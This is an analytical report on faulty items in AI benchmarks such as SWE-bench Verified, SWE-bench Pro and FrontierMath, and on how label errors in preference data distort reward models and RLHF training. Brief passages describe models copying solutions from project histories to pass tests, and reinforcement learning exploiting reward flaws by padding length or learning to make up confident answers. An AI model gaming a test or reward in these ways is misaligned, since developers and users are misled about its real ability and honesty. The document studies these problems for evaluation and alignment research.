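In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the slow progress was due to the models or to faulty problems. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

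The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem of the first kind, a user of the code checker pylint asks for type hints in the tool's diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the request, so a model fails if it solves the problem but gives the function another name. In one problem of the second kind, the project's developers had fixed three separate bugs in a mathematical function at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

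The second team rechecked the faults that engineers reported, which guards against false alarms. Nobody seems to have rechecked the problems where the engineers reported none, so 82 could be an undercount. The figure also comes from OpenAI itself, and nobody independent appears to have recounted it. OpenAI released every label from the 2024 screening, but its account of the 2026 audit gives only percentages and a few examples.

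### What the audit says about all 500

If the auditors were right, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty, or 75 (15%) without the seven "other" cases, which may not concern the tests. Either figure would mean that Epoch's estimate was too low.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems based on o3's failures, and a test that rejects correct solutions makes o3 more likely to fail. Faulty problems are therefore probably much more common among the 138 than among the other 362, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the rest. Some of the other 362 may also be faulty, since a model can sometimes pass an unfair test by luck or from memory.

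A random sample of the remaining problems would settle this. If reviewers checked 100 of the 362 and found five faulty, the estimate for the whole benchmark would be:

(82 + 0.05 × 362) / 500 = 20%, with a 95% margin of about 2.6 points

In *SALUS* (2026), reviewers checked a random sample of 200 of the 1,534 tasks in BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. They found 68 wrong. Because the sample was random, the 34% error rate applies to the full set, give or take about six points. The BIRD team had meanwhile done its own manual review, which left 47 of the 68 unchanged.

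### Why strong models exposed what reviewers had missed

A test usually looks reasonable beside the fix it was written for. To see that the pylint test is unfair, a reviewer has to imagine a correct fix that doesn't use the name `get_annotation`. This is probably why reviewers missed so many faults in the 2024 screening. They were not necessarily experts in the projects, and three people can easily fail to imagine the same alternative. Approval by a project's maintainers doesn't help much either, because they only needed tests that worked for their own fix.

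Strong models write alternative solutions that reviewers didn't think of. OpenAI often saw models correctly fix the one mathematical bug in the description, then fail the tests for two other bugs that the description didn't mention.

A failure also becomes stronger evidence that a problem is faulty as models improve. Suppose 16 in every 100 problems are impossible. A model that solves 40% of the other 84 scores about 34%, roughly GPT-4o's level in 2024. The impossible problems make up only 16 of its 66 failures (24%), so at that level they were hard to distinguish from problems that were simply too difficult. A model that solves 95% of the other 84 scores about 80%, and the impossible problems make up 16 of its 20 failures (79%).

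Physics benchmarks seem to have reached the same stage. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three benchmarks and blamed the benchmark or its grading software for 148 of them and the model for four.

An audit that looks only at failures can also miss faulty problems, because a strong model may solve them if it saw the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a new setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't require, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

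### Tests that accept wrong solutions

The 2024 reviewers rated whether tests rejected valid solutions, but not whether they accepted wrong ones. *RoboBugBench* (2026) criticises this omission and cites a finding that 77% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified have tests that accept at least one incorrect fix.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to half of the 500 problems and reran the fixes submitted by the 30 leading systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 fixes that had passed before, though faulty tests could have rejected some correct fixes. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the *SWE-ABS* team first inspected all 500 problems and found 53 in which the added tests were tied to details of the original fix, the same mistake OpenAI's reviewers were looking for. The team revised or removed those tests.

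### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, withdraws that advice and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and escalated disagreements and doubtful cases. They counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

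The engineers formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis, which limited how much it could influence them. But since they reviewed only flagged tasks, nobody measured how often they would call an ordinary task broken, or how many broken tasks the filter had missed. If 5% of the 445 unflagged tasks were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 34% to 37% of the benchmark.

A model can pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers counted only 482 tasks as sound, so it must have passed at least 105 that they counted as broken. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks with some other main fault, unless the engineers were too strict. Copying may partly explain this.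 The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Outsiders had found similar faults months earlier, though less formally. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Its author had checked 100 random tasks with help from Anthropic's Claude and found that tests were most often too lenient. But one task's tests reject a correct solution, because they date from before the project fixed a bug that made "is not one of" work like "is one of". A commenter who had checked the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. These checks support OpenAI's conclusion that the benchmark has many faults, but they don't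 confirm its count, because each used a different definition of a fault.

### FrontierMath

Epoch's own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, had a similar problem. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its original 350 very difficult problems, which were divided into Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch believed most of the flags were right, but had people review them before it changed any scores.

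The corrected version came out a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Unlike the 59.4%, this 42% refers to the whole benchmark. It could be too low if the models that helped with the review share mistakes with the stored answers. It could also overstate the effect on scores, since a correction to a problem's wording doesn't always change its answer.

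Epoch's list of changes omits the number of reviewers and how they settled disagreements. Outsiders can't easily check the count either, because Epoch keeps all but 12 problems private. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the private ones. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how an outside reader found that the first public sample problem made no sense as stated, which the problem's author confirmed.

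A model can help expose a wrong answer even when its own answer is also wrong. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), mathematicians corrected four answers to their own problems while testing models. Three of the corrected answers matched what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given. In the fourth case, the mathematician's original answer and the model's answer were both wrong.

### Weighting an uneven sample

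An audit of the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym shows how much weighting matters when a team checks some groups of items more often than others. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) had a language model label every task twice, as consistent or as having one of four kinds of inconsistency. The two labels matched on 1,400 tasks. Reviewers then checked 90 of these, two to a task, without seeing the model's labels.

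| Label | Tasks | Checked | Wrong | Tasks that each check represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency | 1,134 | 40 | 0 | 28.4 |
| Coverage inconsistency | 149 | 25 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Joint mismatch | 98 | 18 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Misleading description | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Patch mismatch | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |

Two errors in 90 checks is 2.2%, but both were in a group that makes up 28% of the sample and only 11% of the tasks. Each check in that group represents about six tasks, so the two errors represent about 12 wrong labels:

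(149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25) = 0.85%

Ding and Wu do not treat 0.85% as an upper bound, because groups with no errors in the sample may still contain some. The largest group could change the estimate most. If one of its 40 checks had found an error, the estimate would have risen by 28 labels, from 0.85% to 2.9%. Dividing three by 40 gives an approximate upper limit of 7.5% for that group, or about 85 wrong labels. This limit holds only if the reviewers were always right, and it excludes the 107 tasks on which the model's two labels differed and experts decided.

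Dividing the 90 checks in proportion to group size would have put 73 in the largest group and lowered its limit to about 4%, but it would have left only one or two checks for the two smallest groups combined.

### How a few bad items change a ranking

If a share e of a benchmark's items is faulty, the measured gap between two models is:

(1 − e) × gap on sound items + e × gap on faulty items

Here is an invented benchmark of 500 tasks, 4% of them faulty. Model B has seen more of the original solutions in training:

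| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, of 480 sound tasks | 456 (95%) | 451 (94%) |
| Passed, of 20 faulty tasks | 1 | 8 |
| Score | 91.4% | 91.8% |

Model A does better on the sound tasks but ranks second overall. If A had solved 60% of the sound tasks and B 50%, A would have led by 48 tasks and stayed ahead whatever the results on the 20 faulty ones. A higher overall score guarantees that a model did better on the sound tasks only if its lead is larger than the share of faulty items, and leads of that size are rare near the top of a scale.

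*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that tests were too weak for only 5–8% of tasks in two versions of SWE-bench. These weak tests inflated performance by about two points but changed 24–41% of the leaderboard. When Yu and colleagues applied their stronger tests, the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the system dropped to fifth place.

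Many errors can also leave a ranking nearly unchanged if they affect all models alike. All models' scores rose after the FrontierMath correction, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the order of the models as similar. Correcting a physics benchmark affected models less evenly. Before correction, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 both scored about 47%, a quarter of a point apart. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports scores of 78.7% and 75.7%, respectively, after experts dropped flawed questions and corrected the grading.

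Label errors affect scores more on small benchmarks. Tier 4 of FrontierMath now has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that when Epoch corrected two problems in an earlier version, only GPT-5 Pro and versions of GPT-5.2 got either of them right, so the errors had lowered only the strongest models' scores. Reward-model tests are also sensitive to label errors. Gemini rejected about 2% of the labels in the HH-RLHF test split, a share several times larger than the half-point gain from repairing the training data.

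A team that needs to rank two models with close scores, and plans to drop faulty items, can check only the items that one model passed and the other failed. Dropping any other item leaves the difference in correct answers unchanged. The reviewers shouldn't know which model passed. If the team plans to repair faulty items instead, it has to check more of the benchmark, because two models that failed the same unfair test may get different results on a fair one.

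## What label errors do to reward models and the models trained on them

A wrong label in a test set directly changes a model's score, but the effect of a wrong label in training data depends on the other labels. Errors that don't consistently favour one kind of response largely cancel out, and a developer can make up for them with more data. If the errors mostly favour the same kind of response, the reward model learns to score it highly, and a language model trained against that reward model learns to produce it.

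### Random flips

The first section gave a formula for p, the probability that people prefer response A to response B. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model. Now suppose that chance reverses a share ε of the labels, whatever the responses contain. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the probability that the recorded label favours A:

recorded preference for A = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

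Even if everyone prefers A, this can't exceed 1 − ε. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, a reward model with unlimited training data would learn these gaps:

| True reward gap | True preference for A | Recorded preference | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 1.08 |

The better response still gets the higher reward, as long as ε is below 50%. But the model can hardly distinguish a much better response from an overwhelmingly better one.

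Reinforcement learning then uses these gaps to train the language model, usually with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. In theory, this training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β set to 1, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds by 20, and the shrunken gap of 0.98 multiplies them by only 2.7. The developer can partly compensate by weakening the penalty.

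Random flips also make every pattern in the labels fainter. If people prefer the shorter of two responses 60% of the time, a 25% flip rate reduces this to 55%. It takes about 96 comparisons to measure a preference to within ten percentage points, but about 384 to measure it to within five. In general, flips shrink a preference's distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels needed to detect it grows by roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)²:

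| Flip rate | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 37% | 15 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a limit for DPO and related methods that implies the same growth, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof uses a simplified setting in which the prompts form two clusters. The trained model makes almost no mistakes even at high flip rates if the clusters are well separated and there is enough data, but it needs far more data to tolerate the same rate if they overlap.

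By this estimate, 160,000 comparisons with 25% random flips are about as useful as 40,000 clean ones. That loss may be tolerable. In OpenAI's summarisation project, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so training on a quarter of the data would lower it by a little over two points. By the same arithmetic, repairing HH-RLHF would produce a gain of about 0.2 points, which is within the 0.1–0.6 points that Google's researchers measured.

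### Measured accuracy on a flawed test

Flips in a test set lower the highest score a model can expect. If a reward model is truly right on a share a of comparisons, and the test labels contain random flips, its measured accuracy is:

a × (1 − ε) + (1 − a) × ε

A reward model's measured accuracy is the share of test items where it is right and the label is right, plus the share where it is wrong and matches a wrong label. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 75%, one that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%. The second model's ten-point lead over the third shrinks to five.

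The formula also works backwards:

a = (measured accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The model that Google's researchers trained on the original HH-RLHF data scored 68.45% on the original test labels. Gemini rejected 18.4% of the labels in a random sample of the test split. If that share of the test labels were flipped at random, the model's true accuracy would be about 79%. At a flip rate of 25%, it would be 87%. At 37%, the same calculation gives 121%, which is impossible.

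So although Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their raters on 37% of the sampled comparisons, this can't mean that 37% of the labels throughout the dataset were flipped at random. Some of the disagreements may reflect errors or tastes that the raters shared, which a model can learn and then reproduce on the test.

### Errors with a pattern

In this invented dataset, a third of the comparisons set an honest "I don't know" against a confident, made-up answer. In both versions of the dataset, a fifth of all labels are wrong, but in the second, all the errors come from raters who believe the made-up answer. The reward model has enough data to learn whichever response most labels favour in each kind of comparison.

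| | Random errors | Patterned errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels where one response is made up | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong labels elsewhere | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong labels overall | 20% | 20% |
| Reward model's true accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| Accuracy on test labels with the same errors | 80% | 87% |

The worse reward model gets the higher score because the test counts repeating the raters' mistake as correct. More labels would not fix this. With 1,000 comparisons of the first kind, the developer would measure a 60% preference for made-up answers, give or take three points, and 100,000 comparisons would only narrow that margin to 0.3 points.

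Training a language model can then amplify a modest bias in the labels. Suppose the model initially makes up an answer 5% of the time and admits ignorance otherwise. The 60–40 split in the labels gives the made-up answer a reward advantage of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a made-up answer by e^4.1, or about 58, which raises its frequency to 75%. With random errors, the same training would almost eliminate made-up answers.

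A reward model can also have a serious flaw that its training comparisons never expose. Suppose it gives two points for a correct answer and one point for every extra 100 words. It will rank a correct answer above an incorrect one as long as the incorrect one is less than 200 words longer, which may be true of every pair in the data. But a language model can learn to write 300 more words, and a wrong answer that much longer will score higher than a correct one. Reinforcement learning tends to find such flaws because it reinforces whatever raises the reward.

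Labels made by language models are especially likely to have systematic errors. *DeDPO* (2026), a study of image generators, found that the preferences of a model that judges images differed from human preferences in systematic ways. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, reports that different models make mistakes on the same cases and that all of them are too lenient.

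### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the rate of random flips can allow for it in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a robust version of DPO. The *loss* is the error that training tries to reduce:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 25%, this is 1.5 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.5 times the loss on the reversed one. Its average over correct and flipped labels equals the loss on the correct label. The correction removes the bias but can't restore lost information, so the developer still needs about four times as many labels. At 50%, the denominator is zero, because the labels carry no information.

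According to the guide, flip rates of 5–20% cover most real annotation noise. Several estimates for HH-RLHF are higher, though they may not measure random flips.

Correcting for label errors with a single flip rate can do harm when the errors follow a pattern. In the example above, 40% of labels favour an honest answer over a made-up one. A correction that assumes 20% of labels were flipped at random would estimate the true share as (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20), or 33%, and so would strengthen the reward for making things up.

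### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers usually test how well a training method handles label errors by adding errors to data they treat as correct. In a typical design, described in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), they swap the two responses in each comparison with a fixed probability and use the same flipped labels for every training method.

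*CompassDPO* (2026) did this with PKU-SafeRLHF, a later safety dataset from the BeaverTails team. Every method got worse as the flip rate rose from 0% to 30%. Plain DPO was highly sensitive to the flips, and corrections that assume one flip rate for the whole dataset only slowed the decline.

Other methods try to find the flipped labels during training. In DPO, the reward gap between two responses is how much training has raised the probability of one relative to the other. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses this gap to decide how to treat each comparison. If the gap supports the label, the model trains on the label as usual. If the gap strongly contradicts the label, the model trains mostly on the opposite label. If the gap is close to zero, training discourages a strong preference either way.

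With 30% of labels flipped, a small Qwen model trained this way had a 62% win rate against one trained by plain DPO on the original labels. An older robust method had a win rate of 27%. The test had 80 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. That probably explains why the new method appeared to do better with 20% flipped (71%) than with 5% (67%).

*When Human Preferences Flip* describes a different design, in which flips depend on the comparison. The researchers built a rule from features such as the length of the responses and how predictable their wording was, then reversed every label that the rule selected. They trained a small model, Pythia-1B, by plain DPO on HH_Golden, a dataset in which the better response is usually easy to recognise:

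| Labels flipped | Accuracy on clean test labels | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 27% |

Accuracy stayed close to 100% minus the share of flipped labels. The model had apparently learned the rule behind the flips and applied it to the test comparisons. If the flips had been random, accuracy should have stayed near its original 99%, given enough data.

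Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the model's writing. Flipping a tenth of the labels lowered accuracy by five points but the win rate by 53 points. On UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by language models, flipping 40% of the labels lowered accuracy from 68% to 52%, barely better than guessing, but the win rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

The researchers' own method estimates how likely each label is to be flipped, and it kept accuracy on HH_Golden above 98% throughout. However, it based this estimate on response length, which was one of the features that determined which labels the researchers flipped. A developer with real data doesn't know which features predict the errors, so the method would probably do worse.

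### Removing or flipping suspect labels

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of cleaning real preference data, in a benchmark they call PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama 3 8B on the results by DPO, and scored its responses with a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning. The table gives the average reward for some of the methods:

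| How suspect labels were found and treated | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flipped | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
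| Reward models trained on the same dataset, removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward models trained on the same dataset, flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Labels ignored, only the most complex prompts kept | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing suspect comparisons worked better than flipping their labels. Five of the methods had a removal version and a flipping version, and removal gave the higher reward in 16 of the 20 pairings. Flipping beat leaving the data uncleaned in only three of 20 cases. The best method removed a comparison if at least four of six publicly available reward models scored the rejected response higher.

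Yeh and Li read 50 of the comparisons this method flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Reversing the label doesn't fix a poor prompt, so it is better to remove these comparisons from the dataset.

Cleaning can therefore help for reasons largely unrelated to wrong labels. The method in the last row did not use the labels and kept only 6,000 prompts, yet it had the third-highest average reward across the four datasets. A similar method that chose prompts for variety instead of complexity came second. A fairer test of label cleaning would also remove the same number of comparisons at random, or remove poor prompts first.

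Some of the results are hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the comparisons that all six reward models rejected cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27. Removing those and the ones that a majority rejected raised it from 6.32 to 8.48. Variation between training runs may partly explain this.

The reward-gap method also had an advantage because Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data and reported the best result. On HH-RLHF, these four settings gave rewards of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, with no clear trend.

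GPT-4o also compared responses from the cleaned and uncleaned models on 200 prompts. The benchmark reports a "win-tie rate", which counts a tie as a success for the cleaned model. Two equally good models that tie on 20% of prompts would each have a win-tie rate of 60%, so several of the reported rates between 50% and 65% may not indicate an improvement.

The majority vote of reward models also worked fairly well in other settings. On four other base models, removing the data it flagged raised the average reward in 11 of 16 cases, including every case on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. On HelpSteer2, whose disputed labels NVIDIA had already filtered, it raised the reward for only one of the four models.

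### The weakest tenths of HH-RLHF

An earlier experiment found that flipping labels helped. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the data, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher even after training on the label.

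The researchers sorted the comparisons by this average, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth:

| Part of the data | Performance of a reward model trained on one tenth from it |
|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | Worse than guessing |
| Next fifth | About the same as guessing |
| Remaining three-fifths | Much better than guessing |

Reward models trained on the two tenths of the data with the weakest preferences improved when the researchers flipped the labels. The tenth with the strongest preferences did not produce the best model. Training error on it quickly fell to zero, and the researchers think the model learned superficial patterns.

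GPT-4's agreement with the human labels showed a similar pattern, rising from 16% on the 500 validation comparisons with the lowest averages to 54% on those near zero and 96% on the 500 with the highest.

The result for the weakest tenths was almost guaranteed, though, because the researchers selected those comparisons for having labels that contradicted the general pattern. A model trained only on them learns the opposite pattern. As in the Google audit, such labels may be mistakes or a minority's real preferences.

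### Why the results conflict

Whether to keep, remove or flip suspect labels depends on how many are wrong. If 70 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, flipping them all leaves 70 right and 30 wrong, which is better than removing them. If only 32 are wrong, flipping leaves 32 right and 68 wrong, and keeping the original labels may be better than removing them. Gemini judged 32% of the records flagged in HH-RLHF to be mislabelled. A low share of errors among the suspect labels could also explain why OpenAI's filtering did not help.

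This count treats all labels as equally useful and assumes that each comparison has a right answer. Deleting the flagged HH-RLHF records did help slightly, so the count doesn't explain every result. If both responses are equally good or both are bad, the model learns nothing useful from either label, so it is better to remove the comparison.

Cho and colleagues argue for correcting labels rather than discarding them. In a test with no planted errors, taking out the step that reverses suspect labels lowered their model's average win rate over plain DPO from 59% to 52%. But their method reverses labels only in proportion to the evidence, and this test used UltraFeedback, the dataset on which flipping labels compared best with removing them in PrefCleanBench.

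Methods designed for random flips can fail on real data. On HH_Golden with 10% of labels deliberately flipped, a robust form of DPO that assumes every label is equally likely to be flipped raised the win rate from 34% to 83%. The same kind of correction gave a lower average reward than plain DPO on all four uncleaned datasets in PrefCleanBench. The settings may not have suited the method, but its assumption about flips is also wrong for much real data.

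Real disagreements are more common on close comparisons. For *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to judge each of 512 HH-RLHF comparisons 12 times. They sorted the comparisons by the size of the reward gap, regardless of which response the human had chosen. GPT-4 matched the human label 83% of the time in the 20% of comparisons with the largest gaps. In the 20% with the smallest gaps, it matched less than half the time, and its repeated judgments often conflicted.

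If a quarter of all labels were flipped at random, even a perfect judge would match only about 75% of the labels in the top fifth. The observed match rate of 83% suggests that at most about 17% of labels are flipped at random, though with some 100 comparisons in the group, the margin of error is about seven points. Most of the mismatches therefore probably come from comparisons that are hard to decide.

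An error on a close comparison usually does little harm, because the two responses are almost equally good. In an example from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, someone wants a running routine, and one response asks what kind of running they are interested in while the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. Labels flipped at random in an experiment, by contrast, are just as likely to be on obvious cases, such as one in which a response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other supplies it. Experiments with random flips may therefore exaggerate the harm done by the same number of real errors. They may understate it if comparisons are hard because raters share a misconception, since those errors all push in the same direction.

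Settling close comparisons by adding votes takes many labels. Lin and colleagues calculate that measuring the split to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 81 to 97 labels when between 30% and 70% of people prefer one response.

The evaluator can also make a cleaning method look better than it is. Suppose the reward models used for cleaning score long responses too highly. They will remove labels that favour short responses, and a language model trained on the remaining labels will write longer ones. If the evaluator has the same bias, it will give that model higher scores even if its responses are no better. Using a separate model as the evaluator doesn't prevent this when its biases are similar to those of the reward models used for cleaning.

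Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o against human judgements and found close agreement, but on only 50 comparisons from one dataset. Cho and colleagues' results show that the choice of judge can change win rates considerably. On the same 80 questions, their larger Qwen model had a win rate of 77% over plain DPO when a reward model judged the responses and 61% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. A competing method's win rate fell by a similar amount, from 72% to 55%.

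### Training on corrected labels

No published experiment seems to have trained one reward model on single human labels and another on adjudicated labels for the same comparisons. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical risk score. GPT-4 had extracted the facts used to calculate the original answers.

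Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each answer without seeing the original, and the researchers accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed. Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the cases on which the old and new answers differed most. Their answers matched 74% of the new ones and 20% of the old ones. The researchers estimate that at least 27% of the original labels in the whole test set were wrong or impossible to calculate.

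They then trained a model by reinforcement learning on each set of answers, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the new answers was right 13.5 percentage points more often on the cases the physicians labelled. The researchers chose those cases because they showed large disagreements, so the gain on ordinary cases is probably smaller. The reported 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points looks too narrow to cover the uncertainty from using only 50 cases.

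The original labels also made leading models look 16–23 points less accurate than they were. When answers are numbers, a model's wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label by chance, so the second term of the earlier formula is negligible and measured accuracy is close to a × (1 − ε). With 27% of labels wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time would score about 58%, 22 points too low.

These answers can be calculated from rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about preferences, where correcting a label may only replace one taste with another. It does show that label errors can affect both training and testing when a right answer exists.

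Improving a reward model may also change the final language model less than expected. Pan and colleagues added item-dependent label errors to the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, then trained a reward model while leaving out labels that were inconsistent with similar examples. This reduced the reward model's squared error by 36%. Language models trained with the improved rewards scored one to five points higher out of 100 on three safety tests. The method assumes that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, and the researchers acknowledge that it could fail when the errors also follow a pattern.

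### What a known error rate allows

Broad rankings of models usually stay the same even with a fairly high rate of random label errors. If people prefer one model's responses to another's 60% of the time, randomly flipping 25% of the labels would lower the measured rate to 55%. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about three points, so the better model would still clearly win.

Small differences take far more data to detect. A true preference of 52% would appear as 51%, and distinguishing that from a tie would take about 9,600 comparisons instead of 2,400. Even then, the result would be reliable only if the errors were random. If raters have a slight bias towards long responses and one model writes longer ones, the bias alone could produce a two-point lead.

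A low overall error rate is little evidence that rare safety cases are labelled correctly. A dataset with 100 dangerous answers in 10,000 could be 99% correct even if all 100 were labelled safe. If 5% of labels were instead flipped at random, 95 of the dangerous answers would still be labelled correctly, but about 495 safe answers would be labelled dangerous, so only 16% of the answers with that label would be dangerous. A developer needs separate error rates for safe and dangerous answers, and more than one label on any answer a rater marks as dangerous.

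Minority preferences are the easiest to lose. If one person in ten prefers B and random errors flip a tenth of the labels, B will receive 18% of the labels, half from people who prefer it and half from errors. A method that removes labels because they conflict with the majority will discard both kinds, unless the developer has repeated judgements from the same raters to tell them apart.
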